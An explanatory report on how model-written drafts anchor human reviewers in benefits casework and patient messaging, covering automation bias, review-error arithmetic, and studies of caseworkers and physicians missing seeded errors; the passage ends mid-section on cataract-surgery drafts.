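# Human sign-off on model-written casework drafts: anchoring, review time and rubber-stamping

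## How a pre-written draft shapes a reviewer's decision

Officials in public agencies, courts and hospitals often decide a case by reading a file, reaching a conclusion and signing a text that gives the result and the reasons. Increasingly, a large language model (software that produces text from instructions and source documents) writes a draft first, and the official reviews it. The draft may be a summary, a recommendation or a full decision with reasons. At sign-off, an authorised person adopts the draft as the official decision.

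Sign-off is meant to keep the decision with a person who can answer for it. Rubber-stamping here means that the reviewer would have approved the draft whether or not it was right, which defeats that purpose and cannot be detected from the signature alone.

### One appeal, from file to signature

In an invented example, a woman appeals against the refusal of a disability benefit. Her 140-page file holds the claim form, the first refusal, an assessor's report and her doctor's notes. On page 112 there is a letter from a specialist, who writes that she cannot stand for more than ten minutes. A model processes the file and drafts a three-page decision dismissing the appeal. The draft relies on the assessor's view that she could stand for half an hour, and does not mention the specialist's letter. An appeals officer reads the draft, looks at parts of the file and signs.

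Before the officer saw this case, people had already exercised judgment by choosing the documents for the file and writing the model's instructions. This is why scholars of administration ask whether discretion is passing from frontline officials (street-level bureaucracy) to the designers of systems (system-level bureaucracy). The officer could have read the file and formed a view before reading the draft. She could have checked each statement in the draft against its source, or read beyond the cited pages to see what the draft left out. She could also have accepted every fact in the draft and still given the specialist more weight than the assessor. If she did none of this, her signature only gave the draft legal force.

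Official descriptions of such tools tend to mention that an officer is involved without saying what the officer does. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines the entry for Avola, a decision-support tool for benefits, in an algorithm register (a public list of the algorithms that government bodies use). According to the entry, Avola decides nothing automatically and the caseworker has the final say. The paper calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance" and describes how a caseworker's over-reliance on the tool could lead to a denial of benefits. This scenario is hypothetical and is not evidence that Avola has caused such a denial, but it raises the right question, which is how caseworkers use their final say.

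### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgment too close to the first value or text a person sees. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of participants. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among participants who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

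The anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. In the same paper, students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. Those who saw the sequence in ascending order gave a median answer of 512, and those who saw it in descending order gave 2,250. The right answer is 40,320. They had multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the rest. An officer who reads the opening of a draft closely and skims what follows may similarly be judging the whole draft from its opening.

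An early experiment tested anchoring with risk scores used in criminal justice. Researchers showed online workers short profiles of 40 real defendants from Florida, each with a score from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime within two years. The researchers had lowered the scores by up to three points for one group of workers and raised them by up to three for the other. The workers then gave their own risk scores, which averaged 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second. In a companion experiment with unaltered scores, workers who saw the scores predicted reoffending no more accurately than workers who did not (51.0% against 54.2%, a difference within the range of chance). The workers were not judges, and their answers had no effect on the defendants, so the experiments are better evidence that scores influence people's judgments than of how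 large that influence would be in a courtroom.

Automation bias is a related idea, but it comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This can lead a person to follow a machine's wrong advice, which is an error of commission, or to overlook a problem the machine didn't flag, which is an error of omission. The appeals officer made both errors when she adopted a wrong recommendation and missed the letter on page 112.

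In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that an aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong directives. Eighty students did a simulated flight task, half of them with a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive six times. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges on the same screen were always right. Those with the aid still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. The aid made students worse at the events where it failed, but they did better overall, giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 without it.

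The aided students thought the aid was about 82% reliable when it was actually 94% reliable, so overtrust does not explain this result. In a second experiment, Skitka found that neither a second crew member nor an instruction to verify every directive reduced the errors. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors. If that carries over from a simulated cockpit to an office, a warning about automation bias would help the officer avoid following the wrong recommendation but do little to help them notice the missing letter.

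The same pattern appears in prescribing, which is closer to casework. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that alerts prescribers to mistakes. Correct software support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, found that both experts and novices relax their checking when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions. It adds that the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability, so no single figure will apply to every agency.

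### What a written draft adds to a score

An officer who receives a risk score still has to read the file and find her own reasons. A written draft already contains much of that work, so it can influence her in ways a score cannot.

A draft selects the facts and gives them a tone. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarise news interviews and product reviews, then compared the sentiment of each summary with that of its source. The sentiment differed in 21.86% of cases, for example where a neutral interview became a negative summary. The models were small or old, and the study measured the texts, not their effect on readers. Even so, the mechanism is easy to see in the appeal, where "reports some difficulty with standing" and "cannot stand for more than ten minutes" could describe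 the same woman, but only the second points towards an award.

A draft also puts the issues in order. Alessa and colleagues found that 5.94% of summaries markedly favoured the opening of the source over its middle. On average, summaries also matched the first third of the source slightly more closely than the last third, where page 112 of a 140-page file would fall. The order within the draft matters too. If it begins with doubts about the claimant's credibility, the officer will read the medical evidence with those doubts in mind.

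A draft that gives reasons takes more work to reject than a score, because the officer has to answer an argument and usually replace it, rather than just write down a different conclusion. Reasons don't necessarily make errors easier to spot, either. Summarising earlier experiments, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI advice, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Checking three pages of reasons against a 140-page file may be laborious, even if the reasons are pleasant to read.

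*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how written analyses change readers' answers. The 162 participants, who reported medical training or clinical experience, answered questions from the US medical licensing examination, read a language model's analysis and could then revise their answers. The analyses helped on balance, raising accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%, but in 2.81% of trials a participant switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Among participants who started with the right answer, 10.3% abandoned it when the model was wrong, and 5.6% did so even when the model was right.

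One participant who had correctly answered a question about cervical cancer said they switched to another option because a phrase in the analysis, about disruption of the cell cycle, seemed to point to it. Cheng and colleagues take such accounts as signs of anchoring and deference to authority, but people's explanations of their own mistakes are weak evidence of what caused them. The participants were also better protected than the appeals officer, because they had committed to an answer before they saw the analysis.

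Reviewers have the most difficulty seeing what a draft leaves out. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected written comments from ten physicians on 147 model-written summaries of patient records. The physicians reported missing information 46 times and invented or erroneous information five times. One summary omitted that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note it covered. The tool ran on a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 that could take in only a short stretch of text, so the counts are weak evidence about current models, but a larger count shows the same pattern. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 sentences annotated by clinicians and found an omission rate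 of 3.45% and an invention rate of 1.47%.

Omissions are harder to detect than invented statements, as Kahl and colleagues note, because the draft contains nothing for a reviewer to check against a source. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) found a similar weakness in *Fault Trees*, where they showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start and varied how much the diagrams contained. People were largely insensitive to what was missing, and a diagram with whole branches removed still looked to them like a reasonably full account of the problem. The three-page draft looks complete in much the same way to an officer who has not read the specialist's letter.

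### Why acceptance is no proof of bias

A careful reviewer should still sign a correct draft unchanged. The wheel-of-fortune experiment was clean because the number on the wheel had no bearing on the question about Africa, but a competent draft contains a good deal of information about the file.

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, questions whether a pair of experiments by Rastogi and colleagues show anchoring bias. The experimenters asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class, and told them that the AI model advising them was 85% accurate, though its accuracy in the test was about 60%. When the advice was wrong, workers who had it did worse than unaided workers, which the experimenters read as anchoring bias. Collins replies that people who rely on a source after hearing that it is 85% accurate are using the information they have. He also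 observes from the published charts that in the conditions where workers followed less of the wrong advice, they also followed less of the right advice, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

He also argues that people usually adjust a model's predictions too much, since in most statistical prediction tasks the model alone is more accurate than the person who corrects it. This argument applies less well to casework. Someone predicting exam results from a table of data has little to add to a good statistical model, but an appeals officer has the case file, which sometimes contains a letter that the draft omits. It matters whether she uses that extra information, and her rate of agreement with the drafts doesn't measure this.

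Asking the officer about her reasons might help a little. In *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions*, a commentary by a software design researcher, Yocco (2026) suggests asking experienced users why they stay close to a recommendation. He treats "It's usually right" as a sign of calibrated trust, and the reply that they had no good reason to change it as a sign of anchoring. But an officer who has never checked a draft can also say that the drafts are usually right.

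### Counting what review adds

Three quantities settle whether review improves decisions. Let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects. The wrongful override rate, *w*, is the share of correct drafts that the reviewer makes wrong. The share of signed decisions that are wrong is then:

final error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

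The first term counts wrong drafts that get through, and the second counts correct drafts that the reviewer spoils. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong, the catch rate is 40% and the wrongful override rate is 2%. Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 are wrong, and the reviewer corrects 40 of them and signs 60. She also spoils 18 of the 900 correct drafts. That leaves 78 wrong decisions, or 7.8%, against 10% with no review. These inputs are illustrative, though a 40% catch rate is not far from the rate for the students in Skitka's study, who resisted about 35% of the aid's wrong directives.

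Review helps only when *ec*, the errors it removes, exceeds (1 − *e*)*w*, the errors it adds. For the same reviewer, the two are equal when about 4.8% of drafts are wrong. If only 2% are wrong, her review raises the final error rate to about 3.2%. An agency that buys a better model without changing its review process could therefore end up with reviewers who add more errors than they remove, even though they work just as they did before.

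The acceptance rate is the share of all drafts, right or wrong, that reviewers sign without substantive changes. It is the easiest figure for agencies to collect, but very different situations produce the same rate. In the example it is 94.2%, counting the 60 wrong drafts that got through and the 882 correct ones that the reviewer left alone. This assumes that every change to a wrong draft corrects it.

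| Situation | Wrong drafts (*e*) | Catch rate (*c*) | Wrongful override rate (*w*) | Acceptance rate | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10% | 40% | 2% | 94.2% | 7.8% |
| Good drafts, perfect review | 5.8% | 100% | 0% | 94.2% | 0% |
| Poor drafts, weak review | 30% | 19.3% | 0% | 94.2% | 24.2% |
| Changes made at random | 10% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 94.2% | 14.6% |

An acceptance rate of 100% is hard to interpret, because a reviewer could reach it by carefully checking flawless drafts or by approving drafts of any quality without reading them.

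This limits a proposal in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on AI in public administration. The paper suggests that agencies monitor how often each official rejects the system's recommendation, and it treats never rejecting one, or seeming to do so at random, as evidence that meaningful oversight is absent. The strength of that evidence depends on how many drafts are wrong. Suppose an official catches 40% of wrong drafts, leaves correct drafts unchanged and signs 200 cases. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the chance that she changes nothing is about one in 3,500, so a record with no overrides is strong evidence of absent oversight. If 1% are wrong, the chance is about 45%, and the same record is almost no evidence of it. To interpret her record, the agency therefore needs to find out how many drafts are wrong from a source other than her sign-offs.

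## Benefits caseworkers shown correct and incorrect advice in Los Angeles

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. The caseworkers answered questions about the rules, and most of them saw a written suggestion beside each question. The researchers decided in advance how many suggestions would be wrong, and which ones.

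### How the experiment worked

The questions were about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), particularly California's version, which helps low-income households buy food. The researchers took common mistakes from federal records of state agencies' SNAP errors and used GPT-4 to turn them into 770 multiple-choice questions. At least two SNAP auditors confirmed each answer.

In one question, a client wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The deduction is valid for an older client who receives disability or retirement benefits, but not for a younger adult with no legal disability. A card above the question gives the client's age, disability status and other details, so the caseworker must know the rule and apply it to this client.

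Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions, with four or five options each, and was told not to use Google or a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to a control group without suggestions. The other 94 saw a suggestion beside every question, which appeared gradually as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had generated the suggestions earlier with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and had picked the most helpful correct answer and the most plausible incorrect one. Each caseworker in this group saw between 0 and 21 incorrect suggestions, which gave ten levels of accuracy from 53% to 100%.

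Only five to eight caseworkers saw each accuracy level below 96%, so the averages for groups of levels are more reliable than the result for any single level. In the table, the average accuracy of the suggestions is weighted by the number of caseworkers who saw each level.

| Suggestions | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of suggestions | Average accuracy of caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49.0% |
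| Low quality (53–73%) | 26 | 63.1% | 57.1% |
| Medium quality (80–93%) | 17 | 86.7% | 73.2% |
| High quality (96–100%) | 51 | 97.9% | 76.3% |

The control group scored above the 20% to 25% expected from guessing, but the questions were hard for them. Even low-quality suggestions helped on average. In every group that saw suggestions, though, the caseworkers scored lower than they would have by copying every suggestion. The gap grew from 6 points with low-quality suggestions to almost 22 with high-quality ones.

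### What a wrong suggestion did

The averages don't show what happened on individual questions. For 35 of the questions, the researchers had a plausible wrong suggestion, so they could compare caseworkers who saw the wrong suggestion, the correct one or none.

| Difficulty | Questions | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75.0% | 29.7% | 85.4% |
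| Medium | 11 | 53.9% | 22.2% | 79.1% |
| Hard | 20 | 22.4% | 13.2% | 67.7% |
| All | 35 | 38.0% | 18.5% | 72.9% |

Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, where it had the furthest to fall. Accuracy on these questions dropped from 75.0% to 29.7%, a fall of about three-fifths, although Gosciak and colleagues describe it as about two-thirds. There were only four easy questions, and the researchers sorted questions by difficulty after the experiment, using the control group's scores. A question could therefore count as easy partly because that group had been lucky with it. This probably exaggerates the fall a little, but such luck is unlikely to account for most of a 45-point drop.

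In four questions, like the one about medical travel, the right answer depended on the client's circumstances. The control group answered 33.1% of these correctly, compared with 6.9% for caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion. A suggestion that gave the right rule for a different client would be an easy mistake to miss, because the reasoning would look sound until the caseworker compared it with the card. Four questions are too few for a precise estimate, but this result is closer to casework because most of an appeals officer's job is applying rules to one person's facts.

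### Under-reliance on correct advice

The caseworkers also failed to use much of the good advice they received. Those shown only correct suggestions answered 65% of hard questions correctly, compared with 22% in the control group, but they still got about a third wrong with the right answer beside them. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", because caseworkers' accuracy began to lag once the suggestions were about 80% accurate. The researchers consider this a bigger problem than over-reliance, given how much chatbots may improve. The chatbot that inspired the study, built by a company called Nava, was already past that level, with 85% of the multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

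It may seem odd that the same people could defer too much and too little, but a simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose caseworkers adopt the suggestion on a fixed share of questions, *f*, whether or not it is right, and answer the rest as well as the control group did. If *q* is the accuracy of the suggestions, then:

caseworker accuracy = *f* × *q* + (1 − *f*) × 49%

In the experiment, caseworkers' accuracy rose by 0.565 points for each extra point of accuracy in the suggestions, which puts *f* at about 56%. The formula then predicts scores of 57.0%, 70.3% and 76.6% for the low-, medium- and high-quality groups, whose actual scores were 57.1%, 73.2% and 76.3%. Adopting a little over half of the suggestions, whether correct or incorrect, is therefore enough to produce both failures.

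On the 35 matched questions, caseworkers were also only slightly more responsive to correct suggestions than to incorrect ones. On average, correct suggestions corrected about 56% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong, and incorrect suggestions made wrong about 51% of those that would otherwise have been right.

With a fixed *f*, the gap between caseworkers and suggestions widens steadily as the suggestions improve, so the apparent plateau doesn't require any change at 80%. The medium-quality group scored three points better than the formula predicts, which could mean that scores really do level off above 80%. But that group had only 17 members, so the plateau is not well established, although the gap is.

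Gosciak and colleagues believe that the unused advice reflects a lack of trust. If so, encouraging caseworkers to trust the tool would raise *f* for correct suggestions, but also for wrong ones. The researchers caution that warnings could reduce trust in accurate suggestions. The caseworkers lacked a way to tell which suggestions to follow. The researchers propose showing word-for-word quotations from the policy rules, which a motivated caseworker could check. Nava's chatbot provides these quotations, but the researchers left them out of the experiment.

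In the error formula, the caseworkers had a catch rate of 18.5% on the matched questions and a wrongful override rate of about 27%. A reviewer with those rates would make the final answers more accurate only if more than about 59% of the suggestions were wrong. This standard is harsh on the caseworkers, because the questions were difficult and outside their daily work.

### Time, effort and judging the chatbot

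The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Afterwards, they estimated on average that about 76% of the suggestions had been correct, but their estimates had almost no correlation with the true share (0.04). They also did not follow a poor chatbot's suggestions significantly less often than a good one's.

A caseworker's record of agreeing with earlier suggestions was a better predictor of whether they would agree with the next one. The 56% in the calculation above therefore averages together some caseworkers who accepted most suggestions and others who often kept their own answers. An agency that knew only the average could not tell which officials accepted most suggestions.

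Caseworkers who thought the chatbot was more accurate also scored higher, by about 0.27 points for each extra point in their estimate. The experiment's design favoured caseworkers who trusted the chatbot, so this result doesn't show that trust helps in general. Even the worst chatbot was right 53% of the time, slightly more often than the control group, so following it did not lower scores on average. Caseworkers who put the same trust in a chatbot that was right 30% of the time would have done worse than with no help.

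The suggestions did not save time in the Los Angeles experiment, where the typical time per question was 37 seconds with them and 38 without. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on delays in access to SNAP, mentions shorter service times as one possible benefit of AI, but real use would add the time it takes to write a question to the chatbot. Slightly more than half of the caseworkers with suggestions reported high or very high mental effort, compared with 61% of the control group, a difference within the range of chance. Caseworkers with suggestions adopted many of the wrong answers even though they spent about as long on each question as the control group, which had no suggestions to read, so rushing does not explain why they followed wrong suggestions.

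### From multiple choice to a drafted decision

A drafted decision differs from these suggestions in ways that probably make its errors harder to catch. The caseworkers always had the right answer on the screen as one of four or five options, while an appeals officer who reads a draft sees only the outcome it proposes. All the relevant facts fitted on a card, so the suggestion could not omit a letter from a 140-page file. The caseworkers also had to choose an answer every time, and rejecting the suggestion took no more work than accepting it, whereas an officer who disagrees with a draft has to rewrite it. That extra work may also make officers less likely to ignore good advice, so under-reliance may be less common with drafts.

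The caseworkers advise clients and help them fill in forms, but government eligibility workers decide who receives SNAP. Eligibility workers have more training in the programme and handle a narrower range of benefits. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average, yet only 4% said they were very familiar with the material in the questions, and they thought that about half of the questions resembled their daily work. Eligibility workers would presumably get more answers right unaided, so they would gain less from correct drafts and could lose more from wrong ones. The easy questions are the closest parallel to their position, but the evidence on those questions is the thinnest.

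Another reason for caution is that 37% of participants failed an attention check halfway through, a question that told them to pick an answer they would not otherwise choose. The researchers kept these people in the main results because caseworkers have competing demands on their attention at work too. Excluding them changes the results little. Caseworkers who passed the check scored 59.1%, 76.1% and 76.6% with low-, medium- and high-quality suggestions. They also adopted wrong answers, and on easy questions a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy from 78.7% to 23.9%, a larger fall than in the full group.

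The experiment is least informative for an agency whose drafts are nearly always right, because most of the data on wrong suggestions come from caseworkers who saw them often. The researchers showed wrong suggestions 583 times across the 94 caseworkers who received suggestions. Of these, 432 went to the 26 people with low-quality suggestions and only 49 to the 51 people with high-quality suggestions. The results therefore don't show how well an officer would spot the first bad draft after a hundred good ones.

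### Selective adherence in the Netherlands

The Los Angeles results don't establish automation bias, since the caseworkers might have followed the same wrong advice from a colleague. Testing for it requires comparing how people respond to the same advice from a machine and from a person. Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc made this comparison in the Netherlands. They showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher, and attributed the prediction to either an algorithm or a human expert. They found no evidence of automation bias.

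Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the test in a second study and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow the prediction when it forecast low performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning people follow advice when it fits what they already believe about a group. As in the first study, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

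A third study, with Dutch civil servants, again found no automation bias, but it also found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they offered the explanation after an unexpected result, so it needs a separate test. Until then, the evidence for selective adherence is weaker for officials than for the public.

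*‘Just like I thought’* reports a related result from Dutch police officers, who used a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. This suggests that officials can correct a faulty recommendation when it clashes with their judgment, but are unlikely to use a sound one to correct a bias they already have.

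The Dutch and Los Angeles findings conflict less than they appear to. An experiment that compares a machine's advice with an expert's will find no automation bias if people treat the two much alike, even if they follow a lot of wrong advice from both. The participants also had different grounds for doubting the advice. The Dutch participants had evidence about the teacher that contradicted the prediction, and the police officers had intuitions about their own work. Many of the caseworkers faced rules they barely knew, so they had little basis for doubting a confident paragraph.

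The easy questions don't fit this explanation well. Three-quarters of the control group knew those answers, so if people follow only advice that confirms their judgment, most caseworkers should have rejected the wrong suggestions. They may have had the right answer in mind without being sure of it, and given it up when they read a fluent argument for another one. The experiment can't confirm this, because the caseworkers saw the suggestion together with the question, without first recording their own answer.

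Gosciak and colleagues checked whether the client's identity affected accuracy by changing the client's age or gender in questions where neither affected the right answer. They found no significant difference, with or without suggestions. But they did not vary ethnicity, and a question about how to count a cash gift leaves little room for stereotypes to affect the answer. A disability appeal leaves more, because the officer must decide whether to believe the claimant's account of their pain. If selective adherence occurs there, the officer will miss wrong refusals most often for the claimants she already doubts, and her average catch rate won't show this.

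## Physicians who send replies drafted by a language model

Many of the Los Angeles caseworkers followed wrong advice about rules they barely knew. Physicians who answer patients' messages know their subject far better, and their replies go out under their own names. The messages come through a patient portal, a website or app where patients ask their clinic about symptoms, medicines and test results. A language model drafts a reply from the message and parts of the patient's record, and the physician can start from that draft or write a reply from scratch. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, more than 100 health systems already use generative AI in clinicians' inboxes.

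### Four wrong drafts out of eighteen

The same article describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in 2025 as *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages, each with a model-written draft, and edited the drafts before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained a significant seeded error, a known mistake used to test whether reviewers find it.

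One draft had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, puts the range at 13 to 15. Only five flagged the child's ketoacidosis, and only one physician corrected all four drafts. On average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each physician missed 66.6% of the wrong drafts, which is a catch rate of about a third. (The other counts imply an average of at least 67.5%, but the difference is less than one draft out of the 80 that the physicians reviewed between them.)

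Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each wrong draft without any edits, but 13 to 15 missed the error. So at least four physicians edited each wrong draft and left the mistake in. An agency that treats any edit as a sign of careful review would count them as careful reviewers.

Afterwards, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, 70% that they were accurate and 90% that they were trustworthy. Nineteen of the 20 called them helpful. These good ratings were partly justified, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no significant error. But 19 of the physicians had sent at least one reply with an error in it. Physicians can't account for errors they missed when they rate the drafts, so the ratings are poor evidence of safety.

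Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. This is plausible, but the simulation doesn't test it, because every physician saw the same proportion of wrong drafts, 22%. That is probably higher than in a working clinic, so if good drafts do dull attention, physicians in a clinic would miss an even larger share of the errors. The simulation also had no group of physicians who wrote their replies without drafts, so it can't show how many would have missed the blood clot on their own.

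### What clinicians do with drafts in live use

Clinicians at work seem much more sceptical. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analysed audit logs (automatic records of what users do in a system) for 75 healthcare professionals in New York. Between October 2023 and August 2024, they started from the draft in only 19.4% of cases. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved the model's instructions. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so clinicians had many useless drafts to look past.

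The gain in time was small. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a median response time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, and adds that the time clinicians spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often cancelled the saving. The drafts may explain little of the 24-second difference, because clinicians chose when to use one and may have chosen the messages that were easiest to answer.

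Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, timed each step of 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital. The clinicians started from the draft in 58% of replies, but in more than half of those they kept less than a tenth of it. The times below are medians, so the steps don't add up exactly to the totals.

| How the clinician replied | Replies | Before starting the reply | Writing the reply | Total |
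|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| From the draft, keeping under 10% | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
| From the draft, keeping 10% or more | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |

Clinicians who kept a substantial part of the draft wrote faster but spent longer reading first, and the difference in total time could be due to chance. Among these replies, the typical one matched 86% of the draft on the measure Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues emphasise, but a second measure of word overlap gives 51%.

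Earlier pilots had much the same result. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in 2023. They used 20% of the drafts on average and saved no time, but the 73 who completed surveys before and after reported that their task load fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale and colleagues, 2024) found that physicians in San Diego with access to drafts took longer to read messages, spent no less time replying and wrote longer replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of drafted replies and reports that use was low, editing was nearly universal and time savings were inconsistent in the live pilots.

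These records are from 2023 and 2024, and newer models write drafts that clinicians like better. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system had produced them. On a four-point scale of editing effort, where lower is better, drafts from Epic, a supplier of health-record software, averaged 2.38. Drafts from the hospital's own systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 1.46 and 1.41. Clinicians would presumably use more of these drafts. Low use has limited how many wrong drafts reach patients, and this protection will weaken as drafts become easier to accept, unless they also contain fewer errors.

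### Why physicians discard most drafts and still miss errors

Physicians often discard drafts for reasons unrelated to errors. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much editing drafts would need without observing anyone edit, using messages from the hospital system linked to Dartmouth College. They took a clinician's own reply and used a second language model to check, sentence by sentence, how much of it was already in the draft. Content missing from the draft counted as an addition the clinician would have to make, and draft content that was not in the clinician's reply counted as a deletion.

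The best commercial model Seegmiller and colleagues tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what good replies contain. Its drafts covered 43% of the content in the clinician's reply, but only 20% of the material in the drafts matched anything in that reply. The researchers combine the two measures into a score of 0.26, which they interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. When they used another clinician's reply as the draft, on a sample of 40 messages, the reduction was 24%.

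A competent colleague's reply would therefore have needed about as much rewriting as the best model's draft. Much of the editing probably reflects how each physician likes to answer, and a physician can discard a draft without finding anything wrong with it.

*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth's announcement of the study, says physicians may spend more time editing a draft than they would writing the reply themselves. The study didn't measure this, and the announcement leaves editing time to future work. The Dutch figures slightly support the claim, since replies took longest when clinicians started from a draft and then discarded nearly all of it, but the replies compared were to different messages.

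The New York clinicians were more likely to use drafts that were short, readable and informative, and physicians preferred a neutral tone. A physician can judge most of this at a glance, but she will notice that a draft overlooks a blood clot only if she works out for herself what the patient's symptoms could mean. When she first decides whether to use a draft, she will reject many that are clumsy or off the point, but she can easily accept one that reads well and is wrong.

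A rough calculation shows how little this protects the patients who receive the remaining drafts. In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six radiation oncologists assessed GPT-4 drafts for 100 invented messages from cancer patients. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death, according to the summary in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). If physicians receive 1,000 drafts with that error rate and use 200 of them, chosen purely for style, about 14 of the 200 will be dangerous. If the physicians catch a third of those, as in Biro's simulation, they will correct about five and send about nine.

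If physicians discard 800 drafts for reasons unrelated to mistakes, they send fewer dangerous replies, but the drafts they keep are as likely to be dangerous as the ones they discard. In practice they will discard some drafts because they notice a mistake, which would leave fewer than 14 dangerous replies. The wrong drafts that remain would tend to be those whose mistakes are hardest to notice.

Physicians edit most of the drafts they keep. In a pilot by Afshar and colleagues, also summarised by Hu and colleagues, clinicians used 17.5% of drafts, but only 2.6% with minimal or no edits. In examples from San Diego, physicians kept the pleasantries and rewrote the substance. But the simulation showed that a physician can rewrite part of a draft without correcting the error.

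Chen's experiment is an early sign of how much of a draft can survive editing. Hu and colleagues report that physicians' replies became more consistent when they worked from drafts. Both the drafts and the assisted replies were also longer than the replies physicians wrote alone. This is consistent with physicians adopting some of the drafts' content as well as their wording, although length and consistency are only indirect evidence of that.

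### Leaving advice that is "not completely wrong"

In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing a draft from GPT-4o. When they edited the drafts directly, they changed only 34 of the 144.

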